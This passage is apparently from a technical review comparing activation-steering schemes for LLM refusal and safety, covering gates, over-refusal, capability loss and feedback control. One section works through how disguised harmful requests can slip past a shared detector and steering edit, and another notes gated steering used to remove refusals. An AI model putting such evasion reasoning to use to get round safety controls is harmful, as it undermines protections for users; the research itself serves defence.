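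Good detection doesn't guarantee any control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a probe predicted whether the next event in a story would be social. The probe worked best on Gemma out of four models, but steering along its direction failed to control Gemma's stories in a pilot with 30 stories per condition. The same procedure worked in both directions on OLMo. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of turning a readable signal of correctness into a steering direction. All seven changed the output, but none consistently made it more correct, though the tests were small.

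The objection is strongest for designs whose reading includes the push itself. A-LQR's score at one layer, for instance, includes whatever the controller added at the layer before. Prokopiou and colleagues say that their reading indicates whether the push survived the autoencoder, so it seems to include the push as well. Their evaluation on real notes was therefore essential, and it showed that pitch had changed.

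CLABS is better protected, because its edits can affect its sensor's reading only by changing the words. But words can also bring the reading to its target without having the intended effect. When the task was to continue a friendly greeting with more fear, both CLABS and CFP produced the opening "I'm not a big fan of the word 'fear'". That sentence mentions fear without sounding afraid, and a direction built from texts about fear might not distinguish mentioning fear from expressing it.

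One remedy is to use different directions for detection and steering, as CAST does with its condition and behavior vectors. A variant of FASB partly separates the two. It detects lapses by comparing an activation with the averages for truthful and untruthful answers, and it steers along the difference between those averages instead of along a probe's weights. It scored 83.9 on TruthfulQA, compared with 80.6 for the main version. Because both the detection method and the steering direction changed, the gain can't be attributed to either one.

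Reading the output avoids the problem more thoroughly, and Davaripour's procedure does this for a single answer. Where that is too slow, a developer can at least have a separate judge score a sample of steered replies and check that the sensor's readings still predict the scores. A sensor whose readings predict the scores only on unsteered text is not safe to use in a feedback loop.

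## How the schemes compare on over-refusal, capability and robustness

Most results so far come from papers that introduce a method and usually tune it more carefully than its rivals. Studies that run several schemes on the same models and prompts are a better guide. A handful of these include a gate, but very few include feedback, so they provide more evidence on when to steer than on whether to measure the result.

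### One edit, with and without a gate

The cleanest test of a gate compares the same edit with and without it. *REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The edit adds one vector once, at the third token of the chain of thought. A linear gate reads the activation at that point just before the edit, so the scheme is open-loop.

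The table gives averages over three runs on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama. The harmful requests are 273 prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and a reply counts as safe only if both the chain of thought and the answer are safe. The harmless requests are 500 Alpaca instructions.

| Method | Harmful requests with a safe reply (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Usefulness (0–100) |
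|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.1 | 5.3 | 92.0 |
| REACT edit on every prompt | 82.1 | 10.7 | 87.4 |
| REACT edit with its gate | 82.1 | 5.4 | 91.9 |
| CAST | 65.1 | 5.5 | 91.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 31.9 | 5.6 | 92.1 |

The gate removed almost all of the extra refusals without changing any token in the replies to the harmful requests. On a second harmful set, derived from SORRY-Bench, it lowered the share of safe replies by less than 0.2 points.

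The gate triggered on 4.7 percent of the harmless requests. These false triggers did little damage because the edit is mild. Even when applied to every prompt, it made the model refuse only about 5 more harmless requests in 100. The same false-trigger rate would have caused far more refusals with CAST's original refusal vectors, which made most models refuse nearly everything.

The last two rows don't isolate the effect of a gate, because CAST and AlphaSteer use different vectors. AlphaSteer hardly changed the model here, although it stopped most attacks in its own paper. Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same limited training data and describe their versions as adaptations, not reproductions. AlphaSteer originally used about 14,000 harmless prompts, so it probably had little effect here because it had too little data.

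### Always-on steering, CAST and edited weights

*C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares always-on steering and CAST with a permanent change to the model's weights. Its method, C-Δθ, finds the MLP output channels that contribute most to refusal, then trains only those channels in two copies of the model. Both copies train on the same harmful prompts, one to refuse and the other to comply. The method then adds a multiple of the difference between the copies' weights to the original weights, and the resulting model needs no steering while it runs.

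They tested six models on five categories of harm. For requests about crime, the table shows the percentage of harmless prompts, then of harmful prompts, that each of five models refused.

| Model | Unsteered | Always-on | CAST | C-Δθ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4 / 44.4 | 48.6 / 65.4 | 48.6 / 65.4 | 6.6 / 84.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.6 / 25.4 | 47.2 / 75.2 | 0.6 / 41.2 | 10.8 / 67.0 |
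| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4 / 34.8 | 68.0 / 90.2 | 19.4 / 78.4 | 2.8 / 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 / 42.2 | 25.0 / 84.6 | 1.8 / 81.8 | 2.6 / 83.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.8 / 31.6 | 49.6 / 87.2 | 19.0 / 79.4 | 5.0 / 81.6 |

CAST matched its originally reported performance on only one of these five models, Llama 3.1 8B. On the smallest model, its results equal those of always-on steering, which suggests that the gate triggered on every prompt. The same model's gate for hate speech worked well. With it, the model refused 70.8 percent of harmful prompts and 1.0 percent of harmless ones, so the fault lay in one condition rather than in the model as a whole.

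The refusal formula for CAST also shows where the other gates failed. For harmful prompts, the refusal rate is $R = (1-d)\,r_0 + d\,s$, where $d$ is the share of those prompts that trigger the gate, $s$ is the refusal rate with steering and $r_0$ is the rate without it.

If the unsteered model refuses almost nothing, the refusal rate on harmful prompts is roughly the detection rate times the success rate of steering. For example, if the detector catches 90 percent of harmful prompts and steering works on 90 percent of those, the model refuses about 81 percent.

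Solving for $d$ gives $(R - r_0)/(s - r_0)$, provided that the prompts the gate catches respond like the rest. On Llama 3.2 3B, the gate caught an estimated 32 percent of the harmful prompts. Even a perfect edit would have raised refusals only to about 49 percent, so stronger steering could not have fixed the problem. On Gemma 3 4B, the gate caught about 79 percent of the harmful prompts but also triggered on 28 percent of the harmless ones. For Gemma 2 9B, the estimates are 86 percent of the harmful prompts and 37 percent of the harmless ones.

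C-Δθ has no gate, so its change applies to every input, as does the adjusted refusal vector in OPIUM. C-Δθ's selectivity depends on choosing the right channels. When Kasliwal and colleagues trained the same part of the network on Llama 3.1 8B without selecting channels, the model refused 15.4 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 2.6 percent with selection. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts was similar in both cases.

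They conclude that C-Δθ beats both always-on steering and CAST, but they tuned the methods differently. For C-Δθ, they usually picked a strength for each model and category, and rejected strengths that made the model refuse more than 10 percent of harmless prompts (15 percent for health and legal questions). For always-on steering and CAST, they used one strength per model. Where a model had no published setting, they chose the strength for a high refusal rate on harmful prompts, without limiting refusals of harmless ones. Part of the over-refusal in the "Always-on" column comes from that choice.

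CAST and C-Δθ are described as matched on harmful refusals, but they differ by 26 points on Llama 3.2 3B. On Llama 3.1 8B, where they are closely matched, CAST refused slightly fewer harmful and harmless prompts. The experiments used only one random seed, so this small difference is best treated as a tie.

### Side effects on other behaviors

Refusal rates miss changes in behaviors that nobody meant to steer. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety* (earlier called SteeringControl), measured such changes with 18 datasets that cover nine areas, including bias, flattery, moral judgment and reasoning. Their measure of drift is

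$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i' - y_i)^2},$$

where $y_i$ and $y_i'$ are the scores on an untargeted dataset before and after steering. Shifts of 3 and 4 points on two datasets give a drift of about 3.5. Squaring keeps a gain on one dataset from canceling a loss on another.

The comparison covers three settings. The first excludes any combination of layer and strength that noticeably changes the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions. The second drops that filter and uses whichever combination steers best. The third adds CAST's gate to the second, so the difference between the two shows the gate's effect.

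Without the filter, drift often more than doubled. When steering targeted refusal, the gate brought drift back to about the filtered level and kept the full effect on refusal. Gated steering was usually the most effective setting against hallucination too, and it added little drift. It did badly on bias because the test questions resembled the ordinary instructions used for calibration, which made the gate trigger too often.

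The refusal result does not measure over-refusal, because Siu and colleagues steered the models to stop refusing. They did not test the opposite direction, reasoning that adding a refusal vector is known to make models refuse everything. Their experiment shows that a gate can make removing a safeguard more precise.

A gate also doesn't change what an active edit does. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to contradict its source text less often, the gated model still became more biased and answered some harmful requests.

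Overlap between directions may explain some of this drift. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built separate vectors for declining ambiguous questions, questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and harmful requests. The vectors pointed in partly similar directions, and steering with one also changed how often Qwen 3 4B declined the other kinds of question. A refusal vector can therefore cause a model to decline questions unrelated to safety.

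### Small average losses and total failures

In *SteeringSafety*, steering affected reasoning less than any other area, with an average drift below 2 points for every target. This is reassuring about always-on edits that pass a filter, but a gate can reduce capability in a different way. If it triggers on a whole category of harmless tasks, the model may fail nearly all of them.

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, found that CAST sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 74.6 percent without steering to 0.4 percent, and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 82.9 to 1.1 percent. AdaSteer lowered Llama's score only to 71.8 percent but cut Qwen's to 7.4 percent.

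Overall scores can miss even narrower failures. In the PatchBench study, Canesse and colleagues tested four methods, including always-on steering and CAST with the same refusal vector and strength. Across the four methods, they found that a model could refuse many harmless variations on a harmful request while its MMLU score stayed almost the same.

### A brief push against adaptive strengths

*One Token Can Be Enough* used OLMo 3 7B to test the expectation that adjusting the steering strength throughout a reply preserves capability better than a fixed rule. The fixed rule, called prefix steering, steers only one or five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt, at a constant strength.

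The baselines were constant steering throughout the reply, steering that fades linearly or exponentially, and two adaptive rules, Dynamic Activation Composition and ACT. Dynamic Activation Composition sets the strength according to how much steering would change the next token. ACT measures the target concept with a probe and steers more strongly when the measurement is low.

Three of the five tasks called for safe replies to harmful requests, positive sentiment or politeness. For these tasks, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, measured capability. The other two tasks called for the final answer to a math problem in a particular format, and capability was the share of problems solved.

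In this test, steering a single token generally preserved the most capability. Steering five tokens gave more control but reduced capability somewhat more. Some other rules achieved stronger control on particular tasks, but none, including the adaptive ones, consistently beat this simple open-loop rule on the balance between control and capability.

Zhang and colleagues found a likely reason for safety tasks, where their edit usually works by changing the next word. The model retained about 98 percent of the safety gain when they removed the edit but kept the new word, and lost almost all of it when they kept the edit but forced the original word. If one early word determines whether a reply will be safe, a controller has little left to correct later. This explanation fits the formatting tasks less well, because their effect appeared only after a long stretch of reasoning.

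The comparison gives prefix steering two advantages. Its layer and strength were tuned on 50 examples, while the adaptive rules kept the constants from their original papers, which used other models and vectors. Every prompt in the control tests also called for the target behavior, so a rule could not benefit from being able to withhold steering. A fairer test would mix prompts that call for the behavior with prompts that don't.

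### Gates outside their own domain

The math failures raise the question of how a gate behaves on topics absent from its training data. Kwon and colleagues compared three signals on Llama 3.1 8B, using math problems as harmless prompts and requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench as harmful ones:

- CAST's score at one layer, with a threshold from its usual search.
- Latent Guard, which compares an activation with typical harmful and harmless examples.
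- ALTSTEER's own signal, the cosine similarity between the prompt's last activation and a refusal vector, averaged over all layers. Steering starts when the average is above zero.

CAST wrongly placed many math problems on the steering side of its threshold, while Latent Guard missed many harmful requests. ALTSTEER's signal separated math problems from harmful requests more consistently.

CAST's error is less surprising given that its search finds a threshold separating harmful from harmless training prompts. Math problems may resemble neither group, and the search does not control which side of the threshold they fall on.

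That makes the choice of harmless prompts decisive. These are CAST's results in three studies, all on 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama family:

| Study | Harmless test | Without CAST (%) | With CAST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasliwal and colleagues | Ordinary instructions refused | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary instructions refused | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Kwon and colleagues | XSTest questions answered | 93.6 | 87.6 |
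| Kwon and colleagues | GSM8K problems solved | 74.6 | 0.4 |

From the first two rows alone, a reader would conclude that CAST has almost no side effects. The gate settings also differed considerably, although both teams followed the same procedure on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Kasliwal and colleagues read the model at layer 6 with a threshold of 0.035, while Kwon and colleagues' search gave layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25.

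ALTSTEER's gate is also sensitive to small changes in its threshold. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the gate caught 80.6 percent of harmful prompts, and 98.9 percent of the prompts that triggered it were harmful. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.1 cut the share of triggering prompts that were harmful to 41.1 percent. Given the mix of prompts in the test, the share of harmless prompts that triggered the gate must have risen from under 1 percent to about 90 percent. A new domain that raised the scores by 0.1 would have the same effect.

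Changes in wording are a milder test than changes in topic. For each harmful request, Canesse and colleagues generated ten paraphrases, two translations and seven versions with altered spelling, punctuation or capitals. They report the average refusal rate over the original and these 19 variants. A method that failed on every translation could still score 90 percent, so this average is a weak test of robustness across languages.

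### Refusals that offer an alternative

Kwon and colleagues designed ALTSTEER to improve the content of refusals. They collected two kinds of refusal to the same harmful prompts, one that explained the danger and suggested something safe, and one that only declined. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds gives an "alternative" vector, from which they remove the part that lies along the refusal vector. They add both vectors while the model writes, following a fixed schedule that weakens refusal steering and strengthens alternative steering as the reply goes on.

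The share of replies to harmful requests that contained a safe alternative rose from 22.4 to 61.1 percent on Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 84.3 to 83.1 percent on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Steering also made Llama offer alternatives more often, and the replies that offered one were more likely to contain harmful information. Before steering, 8.6 percent of them did, compared with 18.0 percent after. As a share of all replies, those with both an alternative and harmful information rose from about 2 to 13 percent. Some of them might have contained the harmful information even without an alternative, so the true increase may be smaller.

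The method did not raise Llama's refusal rate, which was unchanged on one of the four sets of harmful requests and about one point lower on the others. This may be because Kwon and colleagues build the gate's refusal vector from harmful prompts that the model refuses, minus harmful prompts that it answers. A high score therefore means that the model is already inclined to refuse. The gate is well suited to improving refusals but tends to miss the harmful requests that the model would answer.

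### When the detector and the edit fail together

A gate and an edit that use the same vector can also fail on the same requests. Suppose a model refuses when its score along the refusal vector passes 2, the gate turns steering on when the score is above 0, and steering adds 1.5. A plainly worded harmful request scores 1, so the gate triggers, steering raises the score to 2.5, and the model refuses. A version written to hide its purpose scores −0.5, so the gate stays off. Even if the gate had triggered, steering would have raised the score only to 1, and the model would not have refused.

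To handle this prompt, the scheme needs both a separate detector and an edit with a fixed target score, as in A-LQR. A separate detector alone might recognize the disguised request, but the push would still be too small. The fixed-target edit would calculate the larger push of 3 needed to reach 2.5.

Average results can hide a weakness that the detector and steering share. Suppose that 90 percent of harmful prompts are plainly worded and the rest are disguised. The detector catches 98 percent of the plain prompts and 20 percent of the disguised ones, while steering works on 95 percent and 30 percent. The overall averages are 90.2 percent for the detector and 88.5 percent for steering, which multiply to about 80 percent. The true combined success rate is higher, about 84 percent, because the two tend to fail on the same prompts. But on disguised prompts, the only kind an attacker would send,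 the combined rate is only 6 percent.

Training the gate and the edit on different data may help. Zhang and colleagues trained REACT's gate on 900 labeled prompts and its edit on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. Both still use the same layer and token, so a prompt whose activations look harmless there could defeat both. Their results also give a reason to separate the locations. Detection improved steadily over the first few tokens of the chain of thought, whereas an edit of fixed size worked best early and then lost much of its effect.

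The best point for an edit can also shift. When Zhang and colleagues inserted a neutral opening before the model's own words, the most effective point moved to the fourth token after the opening, so an edit tied to a fixed token number could come too early.

C-Δθ has no detector to evade. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the refusal rate on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, from 32 percent to between 53 and 92 percent, depending on the category used in training. Running CAST on the same prompts would show how much safety a gated scheme loses when people try to evade its gate.

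### Long conversations

There is much less evidence on conversations. When Kwon and colleagues placed one harmless exchange on a related topic before each of 200 harmful requests, the share that triggered ALTSTEER's gate fell from 93.0 to 89.5 percent. Most of the drop came from one of the two sets of requests, where the share fell from 94 to 88 percent.

These results cover only one earlier exchange, so they can't be used to predict what happens after twenty. The effect should also depend on which tokens the gate uses. ALTSTEER uses the last token, which can reflect the whole context but may give the latest message more weight. CAST averages over all tokens, which dilutes a short request much more. For example, 50 harmful tokens after 950 harmless ones make up only 5 percent of the average.

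The earlier reply in this test also came from the unsteered model, so the test couldn't show whether steering in one turn disturbs the gate in the next.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare even when they appear to measure the same thing. The choice of judge model alone can change them substantially. When Kwon and colleagues rescored the same replies with GPT-4o mini instead of the larger GPT-4o, the share flagged for harmful information rose from 7.7 to 15.8 percent, and ALTSTEER's rate of safe alternatives on Llama fell from 61.1 to 51.9 percent. ALTSTEER still ranked first, so comparisons within a study may depend less on the judge than the absolute numbers do.

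The scores also depend on how safely each model behaved before steering. The reasoning model in *REACT* gave safe replies to 29 percent of the harmful prompts, which left a lot of room for improvement. Llama 3.1 8B already refused 93.5 percent of the AdvBench requests in *ALTSTEER*, so no method could add more than 6.5 points. Canesse and colleagues tested each model only on harmful requests it had answered before steering, so a modest score on their test may represent more improvement than a high score on another.

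Equal strengths do not mean equal amounts of steering, either. *One Token Can Be Enough* estimates how strong a push at one token has to be to have the same immediate effect on attention as weaker pushes at many:

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength used at every token in the set $S$, $\beta$ is the strength of the single push at token $j$, and $a_i$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gets from a later token. If the steered tokens in $S$ together get 40 percent of the attention and token $j$ gets 4 percent, the single push has to be ten times as strong. Prefix steering therefore steers few tokens but may push each of them hard. Comparing methods at the same level of control avoids deciding which one intervenes more.

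Differences in how the steering vectors were built can also make a comparison unfair. Itai and colleagues compared vectors of the same length built from two kinds of data. The first was pairs of questions that differed only in the phrase that should make the model decline, such as a real book title in one and an invented title in the other. The second was questions from unrelated datasets. The matched pairs produced vectors with consistently larger effects. A new controller could therefore outperform its rivals because its vector came from cleaner data, even if its control method is no better.

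Hsu and colleagues compared CLAS with a fixed-strength version that used identical vectors, so a difference in vectors cannot explain CLAS's advantage. CLAS performed better with each of three methods of extracting the vectors. But the comparison does not isolate the benefit of adjusting the strength to the input, because CLAS also learns a separate strength rule for each layer, while the fixed version uses one strength for all layers. Testing CLAS against fixed strengths learned for each layer would separate the two effects.

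Fewer comparisons isolate the effect of feedback. The closest new one tests a variant of ALTSTEER that adjusts steering using the model's refusal score at every token instead of following a timetable. Both versions use the same vectors, layer and initial strengths. On two sets of 100 harmful requests, the timetable version produced 96 and 80 replies that both refused and offered an alternative. The feedback version produced 97 and 83, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The total amount of steering could also differ between the two versions.

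The tests of CLABS, S-PID and ODESteer described earlier don't fully isolate the effect of feedback either, but two controls would. The first steers each prompt with a sequence of strengths recorded while the controller worked on a *different* prompt, which keeps the amount and timing of the steering realistic but breaks its link to the text. In the second, already suggested for CLABS, the controller takes its readings from an unsteered run on the same prompt. Any advantage of full feedback over this second control comes from measuring the effect of the steering.

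Most of these comparisons used small open-weight models. *SteeringSafety* and *REACT* cover models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, C-Δθ covers models with 1 to 12 billion, and the main *ALTSTEER* comparisons used models with 7 and 8 billion. The prefix steering experiments used models with up to 32 billion parameters and the CLAS experiments up to 70 billion, but the comparison of prefix steering with adaptive rules used only the 7-billion-parameter model. Canesse and colleagues also ran all four of their methods on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model that uses only part of its network for each token.
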